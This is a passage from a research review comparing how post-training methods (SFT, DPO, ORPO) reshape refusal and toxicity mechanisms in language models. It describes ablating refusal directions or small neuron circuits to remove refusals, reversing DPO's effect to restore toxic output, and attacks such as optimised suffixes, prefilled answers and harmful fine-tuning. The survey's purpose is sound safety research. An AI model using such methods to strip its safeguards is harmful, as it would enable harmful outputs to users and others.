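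Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar asymmetry in newer models, including the same Qwen and Gemma models. A refusal direction from the tuned model worked in the base model, but one from the base model had limited effect in the tuned model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal direction differed between the base model, a version with SFT only and the finished chat model, so SFT alone can change it. The direction for whether a statement is true stayed much the same across all three.

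These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts in a base model even if another direction separates them better. The findings suggest that the base model already has a mechanism that responds to the chat model's direction, and that tuning changes what activates it.

### Whether base models learned refusal from chatbots

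Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining text may well have contained chatbot refusals. Readers of the LessWrong post objected that these were hardly base models in the usual sense. Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining text for Qwen2 and mixed in instruction data, and they may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. The post acknowledges the lack of information about both models as a limitation.

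Chatbot text in the training data cannot easily explain refusals by LLaMA 1, because its web data all predate ChatGPT. One reader also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection published in 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them with a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of the latter were incompetent refusals. The researchers' best guess is that the web contains many sentences in which people say they can't help because they don't know how. A base model also predicts what a given character would say, and another reader pointed out that it would probably portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples than an "assistant".

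Researchers can check Olmo 3's training data directly. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the 7-billion-parameter base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests in the XSTest test set. It refused only 5.5% of the safe requests, which are worded like unsafe ones, so its refusals were far from random. Some of them sound exactly like a chatbot's ("I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that"). Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the model's pretraining and midtraining data that contain paragraphs beginning with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI".

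The base model's behaviour also depended heavily on how its answer began. When Wang and colleagues started the answer with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay", the model refused 81.9% of the unsafe requests and answered 0.2% harmfully. When they started it with a space and "Okay,", it refused 38.3% and answered 42.4% harmfully. "Okay" is the first word of 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the midtraining data, and the activations right after the full-stop opening closely resembled those from such traces. Some of this base model's caution therefore probably comes from text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues proved a link of this kind for mathematical reasoning by editing the training data, but they did not do so for refusal, where the evidence is only correlational.

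Chatbot transcripts in pretraining data complicate tests of the strengthening hypothesis, because a base model that learned from them has already received a weaker form of another model's safety tuning. If its own tuning then reuses the same mechanism, that is little evidence of what a model learns from ordinary human text.

### SafeEvo's search for refusal circuits

A refusal direction describes a pattern in the activations but not which parts of the network produce it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched for those parts among the neurons of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately within every layer. They gave each neuron a switch, called a mask, and trained only the switches while the model's weights stayed frozen. The loss has three terms:

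$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}}(C)+\mathcal L_{\text{comply}}(\bar C)+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(C)$$

The circuit $C$ is the set of MLP neurons whose switches are on, and $\bar C$ is the set of all other MLP neurons. The first term is low when the model, running with only the circuit's neurons, assigns a high probability to written refusals. The second is low when the model without the circuit assigns a high probability to harmful answers to the same requests. The third penalises large circuits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

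A switch that can only be on or off has no useful gradient, so Yu and colleagues gave each switch an underlying value between 0 and 1. The network ran with the rounded value, but training adjusted the underlying one as if there had been no rounding. They trained the switches on 100 harmful requests and kept the neurons with the highest scores, less than 1% of the total in each model.

The intact models refused 48.0% (Llama-3-8B), 35.2% (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 15.6% (Mistral-7B) of harmful requests from a different dataset. The circuits alone refused all of them, and the models without their circuits refused none. Yu and colleagues also removed each circuit and tested the model on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For comparison, they removed an equally large random set of neurons.

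| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal rate | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| | ASR | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal rate | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| | ASR | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusal rate | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | ASR | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

*Refusal rate and ASR can add up to more than 100% because separate classifiers judge them, and an answer may open with a refusal and still contain harmful material.*

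The third model, Mistral, is not a base model. The main text calls it pretrained only, but the appendix labels it as the Instruct version, and Yu and colleagues explain that Mistral's base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. The evidence about base models therefore comes only from Llama and Qwen. Removing random neurons from Qwen nearly doubled its attack success rate (ASR), which was much of the effect of removing the targeted neurons. The Llama result is clearer because removing random neurons hardly changed its ASR.

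Training the switches is itself a kind of tuning, so the isolated circuits' perfect refusal rate is weaker evidence of an existing refusal mechanism. With more than a million switches to set, the search could have built a network that refuses from parts that did not previously work together. The reported rates also cover only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused every request would have scored 100% too. The removal experiment is better evidence because it eliminated refusals that the base models had given on their own. But the loss selected the circuit partly for making the rest of the network comply once it was removed, and some of the rise in ASR may come from that selection.

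### How stable the circuits are

Yu and colleagues then used SFT to train the Llama base model to refuse, and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, starting each time from the circuit found at the previous one. They measured the overlap between circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap between successive circuits fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit overlapped by about 0.60 with those found after several tuning steps. But circuits from independent searches of a single checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26 on average, although each could produce refusals alone.

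Two equally large circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.26 share about 41% of their neurons. This is far above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 1% of the neurons would have a similarity of about 0.005. Still, most of the neurons in one circuit are missing from another that does the same job. The much higher similarities between checkpoints partly reflect the method, because a search that starts from an old circuit tends to end near it. These similarities are therefore weak evidence that SFT kept the base model's circuit.

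The low overlap is also hard to reconcile with the removal experiment. If a model had several independent refusal circuits, removing one should have left the others working, yet refusals fell almost to zero. The circuits may all rely on a shared core. Or the search, because it rewarded compliance in the rest of the network, may have found neurons whose removal disrupts refusal in general.

### DPO confined to the circuit

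*SafeEvo* uses DPO only to test whether the circuit is a good place to make changes. Yu and colleagues trained the same three models on pairs of safe and harmful answers, letting DPO change only the circuit's neurons. For Llama and Qwen, the reference model was the base model, with no SFT in between, which is unusual and makes the test directly relevant to preference tuning. They compared the results with DPO on an equal number of random neurons and with ordinary DPO, which could change all the MLP and attention layers. All the runs used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

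| Model | HarmBench ASR before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After DPO on random neurons | After DPO on the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 17.0% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 16.4% | 37.7% | 7.6% |

For Llama, most of the advantage over ordinary DPO came from restricting the changes to a few neurons, regardless of which ones. For Qwen, all three methods reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero and differed only in how often the model then refused harmless requests (34.8% after ordinary DPO, 8.0% with random neurons and 17.6% with the circuit). Choosing the right neurons made a large difference only for Mistral, which already had instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues also repeated a comparison with four training seeds, and the averages suggest that it used SFT. In that comparison, the circuit did better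 than random neurons in every model. For Llama, the ASR was 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random neurons.

The low attack success rate did not carry over to every kind of harmful request. On 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, the Llama model still gave harmful answers 48.5% of the time after DPO on the circuit, down from 64.5%.

The test shows that DPO can produce refusals by changing neurons that the base model already needed for refusing. Yu and colleagues tracked the circuit only during SFT, so they did not examine whether DPO would change those same neurons if it were free to change any.

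### Features that take on a new role

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) compared base and chat models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models. The dictionaries described the chat versions' activations only 7–9% less well, even though different features were often active in the two versions.

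They then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. From each list, they built an approximation of the chat model's refusal direction and ablated it in the chat model. Ablating the approximation from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as ablating the real refusal direction did. Ablating the one from the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's approximation on harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, while adding the base model's caused them less than 5% of the time.

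Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. This fits the strengthening view in that the parts of the mechanism come from pretraining. But in the simplest version of that view, tuning would amplify the features the base model already used to respond to harmful requests, whereas in Gemma-2-2B it mostly recruited other features.

The method could not have found new features, because the dictionary came from the base model. The 64 features also left about 74% of the refusal direction unexplained, and some of that remainder may be new.

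### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

The features may have changed roles because a model can recognise harm without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations in chat versions of Llama and Qwen at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the first position, activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the second, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so activations for harmful requests that it would accept resembled those for harmless requests.

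Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness from the first position and one for refusal from the second. Adding either made the models refuse harmless requests. To test whether the two directions did the same thing, they asked the models whether a request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, which are therefore nearly at right angles.

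*HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differ most in the late layers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applies the distinction to languages with little training data, where models represent a request as harmful but fail to act on that representation.

All of this evidence comes from tuned models, but it is consistent with models learning to recognise harm in pretraining and learning to refuse because of it only in tuning. The similarity test of Arditi and colleagues would give the same result if tuning instead strengthened refusal learned in pretraining. The ablations in the LessWrong post fit this account less well, because the direction already controlled refusals in Gemma and Qwen before tuning. But these two models may have learned from chatbot text, and ablation failed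 in LLaMA 1, which had not.

### What a shared mechanism implies

Adding a refusal direction is a weaker test of a shared mechanism than ablating that direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in chat models, including refusals of crime-related requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. A chat model's direction could therefore cause refusals in a base model even if the two models normally refuse through different mechanisms.

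The differences between the directions were clearer under ablation. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the chat models still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were too vague or beyond their abilities. LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals may be of this second kind, which would explain why ablating a direction computed from harmful requests did not stop them.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction, and that representations from safety refusals transfer to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. Pretraining may therefore supply a general ability to decline, learned largely from text in which people say they can't help, and tuning may then make that ability more specific to harm.

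The evidence that preference tuning reuses mechanisms from pretraining is fairly good. Some base models refuse, the chat model's refusal direction works in them, and disabling small sets of their neurons stops the refusals. However, reuse is only part of the strengthening hypothesis, which also predicts that a base model with a stronger mechanism gains more from the same tuning. None of these studies varied the strength of the mechanism while keeping everything else the same. Reuse is also compatible with overlay, as the early-token pattern suggested.

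The inference is weaker still if many different circuits can produce refusals, because tuning may not build on the one found in a base model. A developer who strengthens that circuit during pretraining may then see no benefit after tuning. A more direct test would be to remove the circuit from a base model, apply the usual SFT and DPO, and measure how many more examples the model needs than an intact one before it refuses reliably. If it needed no more, tuning would not have depended on that circuit.

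## What preference tuning changes inside the network

Comparing the same network before and after preference tuning is a direct way to look for an overlay. The best-known comparison studied toxic language, not refusal, and applied DPO directly to a base model, without SFT first. Its conclusion that DPO leaves the harmful capability in place and bypasses it is the main evidence for an overlay from inside the network. Later work confirmed that the capability survives but changed the explanation of how DPO suppresses it.

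### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters in 24 layers. Each layer has an MLP block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of 1,024 numbers, a key vector $\mathbf k_i$ and a value vector $\mathbf v_i$. The block adds the following to the current activation $\mathbf x$:

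$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf x)=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf v_i,\qquad m_i=g(\mathbf k_i\cdot\mathbf x)$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or nearly zero. The key therefore determines how active the neuron is, and the value vector is what an active neuron adds to the activation. Because the network's last step turns the activation into a score for every possible next token, each value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

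To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe on a public collection of 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, using the last layer's activations averaged over each comment. Because the probe is a direction in activation space, they could search the network for the value vectors closest to it in direction. One of these mainly promoted swear words, and another promoted insults such as "idiots" and "stupid".

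They then checked that the vectors contribute to toxic text. They had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, and subtracted one vector at a time from the last layer's activations. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted a single neuron's value vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe direction.

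### How DPO bypassed them

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs by having GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia in two ways. For the preferred continuation, GPT-2 picked the most likely token at every step. For the rejected one, the researchers used the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity while it wrote. Training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

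Tuning hardly changed the weights, and every parameter vector, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Yet the toxic neurons were much less active on the toxic prompts than before. Lee and colleagues attribute this to an "offset", a consistent shift in the activations that builds up from tiny weight changes in the earlier layers. As an invented example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and receives the activation (2, 3). Its input is then 2, and it is strongly active. An offset of (−2.5, 0) lowers the input to −0.5, which leaves the neuron almost inactive although its key and value haven't changed.

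Most of the value vectors in the earlier layers changed in the direction opposite to the offset. They still contribute to it because most neurons have slightly negative activations on any given prompt, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction. Thousands of nearly inactive neurons each add a little to the offset, so no single weight has to change much.

Lee and colleagues conclude that capabilities from pretraining "are not removed, but rather bypassed". To confirm this, they reversed the effect of tuning with a small edit to the tuned model and no further training. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before tuning, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit. Such a small edit could hardly have taught the model to write toxic text, so the ability must have remained after tuning.

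Two features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. Lee and colleagues used the same probe to identify the toxic neurons and to produce the rejected texts, so DPO trained the model to avoid the direction they then examined for changes. They also did not run SFT on comparable data, so the tiny weight changes may not be specific to preference tuning. They suspected that the KL penalty behind DPO kept the changes small. But in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found minimal changes to the MLP weights after both SFT and DPO in experiments with artificial data, and ordinary SFT has no such penalty. In their account, the changes send unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a weight matrix turns into zero. Disguised harmful requests get through because their activations look more like those of safe inputs.

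### What the toxic neurons leave unexplained

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, re-examined the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using GPT-2 medium and three larger base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. DPO on the same kind of toxicity pairs cut toxicity scores by at least half, for example from 0.496 to 0.241 in Llama. They then set only the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this change should have reproduced most of the reduction.

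The 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe accounted for only 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Neurons that promote recognisably toxic words accounted for less than 2% in each of the three larger models.

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from slight changes in activation across all the MLP neurons, averaging 0.7% in Llama and 16.7% in Mistral. After DPO, 52–58% of the neurons in each model added less in the toxic direction, while the rest added more. These opposing changes largely cancelled, leaving a net fall in toxicity.

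Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that became less toxic into four groups, according to whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from the toxicity probe and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron with a positive activation and a vector that points towards toxicity adds toxicity, and DPO lowers its activation. A neuron with a negative activation and a vector that points away also adds a little toxicity, because a negative activation reverses the vector's direction, and DPO raises its activation. Neurons in the other two groups already reduce toxicity, and DPO makes them reduce it more. Yang and colleagues set each group's activations to their post-DPO values, one group after another, which allows a rough estimate of how much of DPO's effect the four groups reproduce together.

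| Neuron groups given their post-DPO activations | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus anti-toxic-aligned, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus toxic-aligned, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus anti-toxic-aligned, positive (all four) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

*Share of DPO's reduction in toxicity, calculated from the scores that Yang and colleagues report. Above 100%, the model was less toxic than after DPO. The contribution of each group depends on the order in which they are added.*

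The earlier account covered only the first group, which matters far more in GPT-2 than in the larger models. GPT-2 was therefore an unrepresentative model for discovering the mechanism.

The four groups classify neurons more than they identify separate mechanisms. Any neuron that becomes less toxic must belong to one of them, and in Llama each group contains about a quarter of the 239,460 such neurons, as one would expect if the signs were random. The groups sometimes outperform DPO, which is unsurprising because they leave out every neuron that DPO made more toxic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity may not lie along a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could count as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another.

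Yang and colleagues' evidence still supports replacing the first explanation with a broader one, in which DPO shifts the whole MLP slightly and the shifts add up to less toxicity. They also imitated this without training by adjusting about half of each base model's neurons by roughly 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, but the quality of the text also fell somewhat. The broader explanation is still consistent with the capability surviving. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suspect that such shallow safety may be a downside of staying close to the pretrained model.

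*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports a much more concentrated effect in a DPO-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, shifted it most towards the preferred answers in a narrow band of middle layers. This does not necessarily conflict with the neuron-level results, because activations in a middle layer carry the accumulated effect of weight changes in earlier layers. Their importance therefore does not show that the changed weights are in that layer. The experiment also covered only one pair of models and used general preference data instead of toxic text.

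### Where SFT and ORPO place refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem examined refusal itself. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three separate ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that include reasoning about safety before the decision, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and penalises the rejected one in a single stage. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model.

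| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ASR | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ASR | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

*ASR covers 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, some plain and some disguised. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.*

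To locate refusal, researchers swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a refusing first word over a complying one. The late layers mattered most after all three kinds of training. In Llama after SFT, the strongest influence came from a single attention head in layer 30, a component that carries information from one token to another, and it worked against refusal. After ORPO, that head had less than half as much influence, and the effect was spread over several MLP blocks.

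The other two models do not show this contrast. In Gemma, many components contributed about equally to refusal after both SFT and ORPO, and in Qwen, late MLP blocks promoted refusal after both. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. The location of refusal in the network therefore seems to depend more on the model, and on whether it reasons first, than on whether it was trained by imitation or on preferences.

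Even the Llama contrast may come from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but the two SFT versions used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO version used 11,179 safety prompts, nearly three times as many. This difference could explain much of ORPO's lower ASR and perhaps its more diffuse pattern. The ranking of components in Gemma was also unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts, with correlations of only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO.

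### Whether safety has its own region of weight space

Some defences against later fine-tuning assume that safety tuning changes the weights along a distinct set of directions, which a developer could protect. If preference tuning added a cleanly separate layer of safety, it might show up as such directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for them in five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

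The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version or of a version they had tuned for safety. Singular value decomposition then split the difference into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The researchers trained the tuned models further, on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the top-ranked directions.

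Those directions were effective for both kinds of training. In the chat version of Llama-3.2 1B, keeping the top quarter of the directions raised mathematics accuracy from 13% to 21%, compared with 16–17% for random choices. For the model trained on harmful answers, the same directions raised the harmfulness score from 2.80 to 3.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.05–3.11 for random choices. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top directions from a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, its harmfulness and its gains in mathematics fell together.

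Another test compared the main directions of the different weight changes. If safety had its own region, the changes from harmful training should overlap most with the reverse of those from safety tuning, since both make a model less safe. Instead, they overlapped more with the changes from mathematics training.

These results come from finished chat models and from models tuned with SFT. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the weight analyses on a Llama-3.2 1B model tuned for safety with DPO alone, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. They found the same pattern, with DPO-trained safety not occupying a linear region of its own, at least in this small model.

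This result counts against the most literal version of overlay, in which safety could be removed without changing anything else. A weaker version is still possible, because later training can remove safety even if it also changes other things. The result is not good evidence for strengthening either, because the shared directions may be those in which any change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour.

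The result is also consistent with the existence of a refusal direction. That direction lies in the activations, and Ponkshe and colleagues point out that it can control refusal in one fixed model without being a stable, safety-only region that survives further training. They did find that harmful prompts and mathematics problems produce activations in overlapping regions. This kind of overlap does not prevent a probe from telling them apart, because two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still occupy different positions.

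### Harmfulness stays readable when refusal weakens

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether safety is an overlay, by examining what disappears when a model stops refusing. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. All the fine-tuning was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmless data, so the results show how refusal weakens after post-training, not what DPO does. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions, which the paper defines as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

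They trained probes on each original chat model to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. Each model had probes at the two places that Zhao, Huang and colleagues had linked to harmfulness and refusal respectively: the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. To measure how well the probes still worked, Cao and colleagues used

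$$\text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}},\qquad d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

Here the two $\mu$ are the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, and $s$ is the typical spread of scores within each group. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as before, and 0.5 means the separation has halved.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, median retention was 0.38 in the models with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. At that point, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, most of all for the requests that the model went on to answer. For example, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one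 scores 1, Llama-3.1-8B's score for a request about robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on general instructions. After training on school mathematics, the score was 1.01, and the model still refused.

Models with lower retention at the end of the prompt showed larger rises in harmful compliance (rank correlation −0.87). Some of the loss was unrelated to safety, since a probe for whether a request was long or short also did worse there, with a median retention of 0.58 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.72 in the others. Training a new harmfulness probe on each fine-tuned model raised the median retention from 0.38 to 0.67, so some of the information was still present in a different form.

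The near-perfect result at the end of the request is also partly due to the test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes could partly rely on differences in style. On requests from collections the probes had not seen, median retention at the end of the request was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusal, still well above the 0.46 at the end of the prompt. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

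This is fairly strong evidence that refusal can erode without the model losing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It fits overlay, since the part that weakens is close to the answer and the surviving ability to recognise harm could come from pretraining. It also fits strengthening, if preference tuning strengthened a link between recognising harm and refusing, and benign fine-tuning then weakened it. The retention figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compare each model with the chat model it came from, not with the base model.

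### Surviving capability and the choice between hypotheses

There is a strong case that preference tuning leaves harmful capability in place. Du and colleagues also found that post-training in general does not change where a model stores factual knowledge. But harmful capability could survive whether preference tuning strengthens the safety learned in pretraining or overlays it. To tell which is happening, we need to know whether the mechanism that suppresses harmful output is new or was already active in the base model.

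The toxicity studies give mixed evidence on whether preference tuning strengthens or overlays the safety learned in pretraining. The offset in GPT-2 looks like an overlay, because DPO created it and left the toxic neurons unchanged. The effect in the larger models looks a little more like strengthening, since part of it comes from existing anti-toxic neurons becoming more active. But "anti-toxic" only means that a neuron's value vector points away from the probe, as about half of all vectors would by chance. The strengthening hypothesis would require that these neurons already held back toxic text in the base model, and nobody has shown that they did.

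Toxicity in continued text is also a poor proxy for refusal. After DPO, GPT-2 continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of a swear word, without having to recognise a request, judge that answering would do harm, or decline. The preferred texts were already GPT-2's own most likely continuations of ordinary sentences, so DPO only had to steer the model away from toxic ones. But a base model that seldom refuses has to learn to refuse, and the tiny, widely spread changes that suppressed swearing may not be enough for that.

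## How attack success is used to tell the hypotheses apart

Comparisons of the network's internals have not shown whether the mechanism that suppresses harmful answers was already active before tuning. Another approach is to tune two different base models identically and compare their behavior, measured by attack success rate (ASR). The results are hard to interpret because ASR also depends on the choice of test, the scale, the judge and several model properties that have little to do with safety.

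### Two base models and one tuning recipe

The design needs two base models with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training settings. One is trained on ordinary text, and the other is a safety-oriented base model, whose developers filtered, rewrote, labelled or supplemented the pretraining text to make it safer. Both then get the same tuning on the same data, followed by the same benign fine-tuning, usually on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR) before tuning, after tuning and after benign fine-tuning. Comparing the first two measurements shows what tuning added to each base model, and the third shows how much of that lasts.

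Maini and colleagues used this sequence to test their safety-oriented model, SafeLM. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed in how early safety-oriented text entered pretraining. Both studies tuned with SFT, not DPO. A study of preference tuning needs an extra measurement at the SFT checkpoint, because otherwise refusals that SFT taught are attributed to DPO.

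One model of each kind is also a small sample. Sam and colleagues computed their error bars from five rounds of sampled answers, not from five separately pretrained models, so the error bars do not measure how much two pretraining runs might differ by chance.

### Tests from weakest to strongest

| Test | What the tester controls | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Completion prompts | The beginning of a text | Whether a base model tends to continue harmful text |
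| Direct requests | A plainly worded request | Whether the model refuses in ordinary use |
| Optimised suffixes | A string added to the request, found by automated search | How easily the input alone can dislodge a refusal |
| Answers begun in advance | The first words of the answer | Whether the model can still stop after it has started to comply |
| Benign fine-tuning | The weights, through harmless data | Whether refusal survives training that does not target it |
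| Harmful fine-tuning | The weights, through harmful answers | How quickly training can make the model comply |

A base model may not treat a request as something to answer, so researchers test it with completion prompts. Maini and colleagues made theirs by rewriting requests from existing test sets as the beginnings of texts. Scores on these prompts are not comparable with scores on direct requests, and both SFT studies gave completion prompts to the base models and requests to the tuned ones. The fall in ASR between the two stages therefore partly reflects the change of test. It is safer to compare differently pretrained models at the same stage.

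Direct requests are easy to refuse because safety tuning data contain many similar ones. Optimised suffixes are harder, but as Qi and colleagues point out, the search for them usually aims to make the model open with a phrase of agreement, so this test mostly concerns the first few tokens. The search runs separately against each model, so the comparison is fair only if both models face the same amount of searching. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, the timing of the safety-oriented text made no noticeable difference to how well suffixes worked. It did make a difference after benign fine-tuning, so whether two base models look different can depend on the test.

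Starting the answer for the model skips the opening tokens, where ordinary safety tuning has most of its effect, so a low ASR on this test is better evidence that safety extends further into the answer. However, developers can train a model specifically to resist this attack, as the recovery examples showed.

Fine-tuning attacks change the model's weights. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. After an attack this strong, most models score near the maximum, so differences between them are hard to see. Harmful fine-tuning also teaches compliance directly, so a high ASR afterwards may be weak evidence of how the model would have behaved before. Benign fine-tuning is more useful for comparing the hypotheses because its data contain no harmful answers to imitate.

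Results also depend on what the model's provider can do. *Beyond Safe Data* compared an ordinary model, SafeLM and a model whose pretraining text included regular judgements of how safe that text was. All three had an ASR near zero on direct requests. After harmful fine-tuning, ASR exceeded 75% for the first two models but was only 7% for the third. However, the provider had mixed about 30 safety examples into the fine-tuning data for every model, and had changed the prompt format at test time for the third model only. Without the safety examples and the format change, the third model's ASR was 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and it rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning.

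### A worked example on two scales

Suppose researchers apply DPO directly to two base models, one standard and one safety-oriented, then train both on school mathematics. All the attack success rates in the table are invented.

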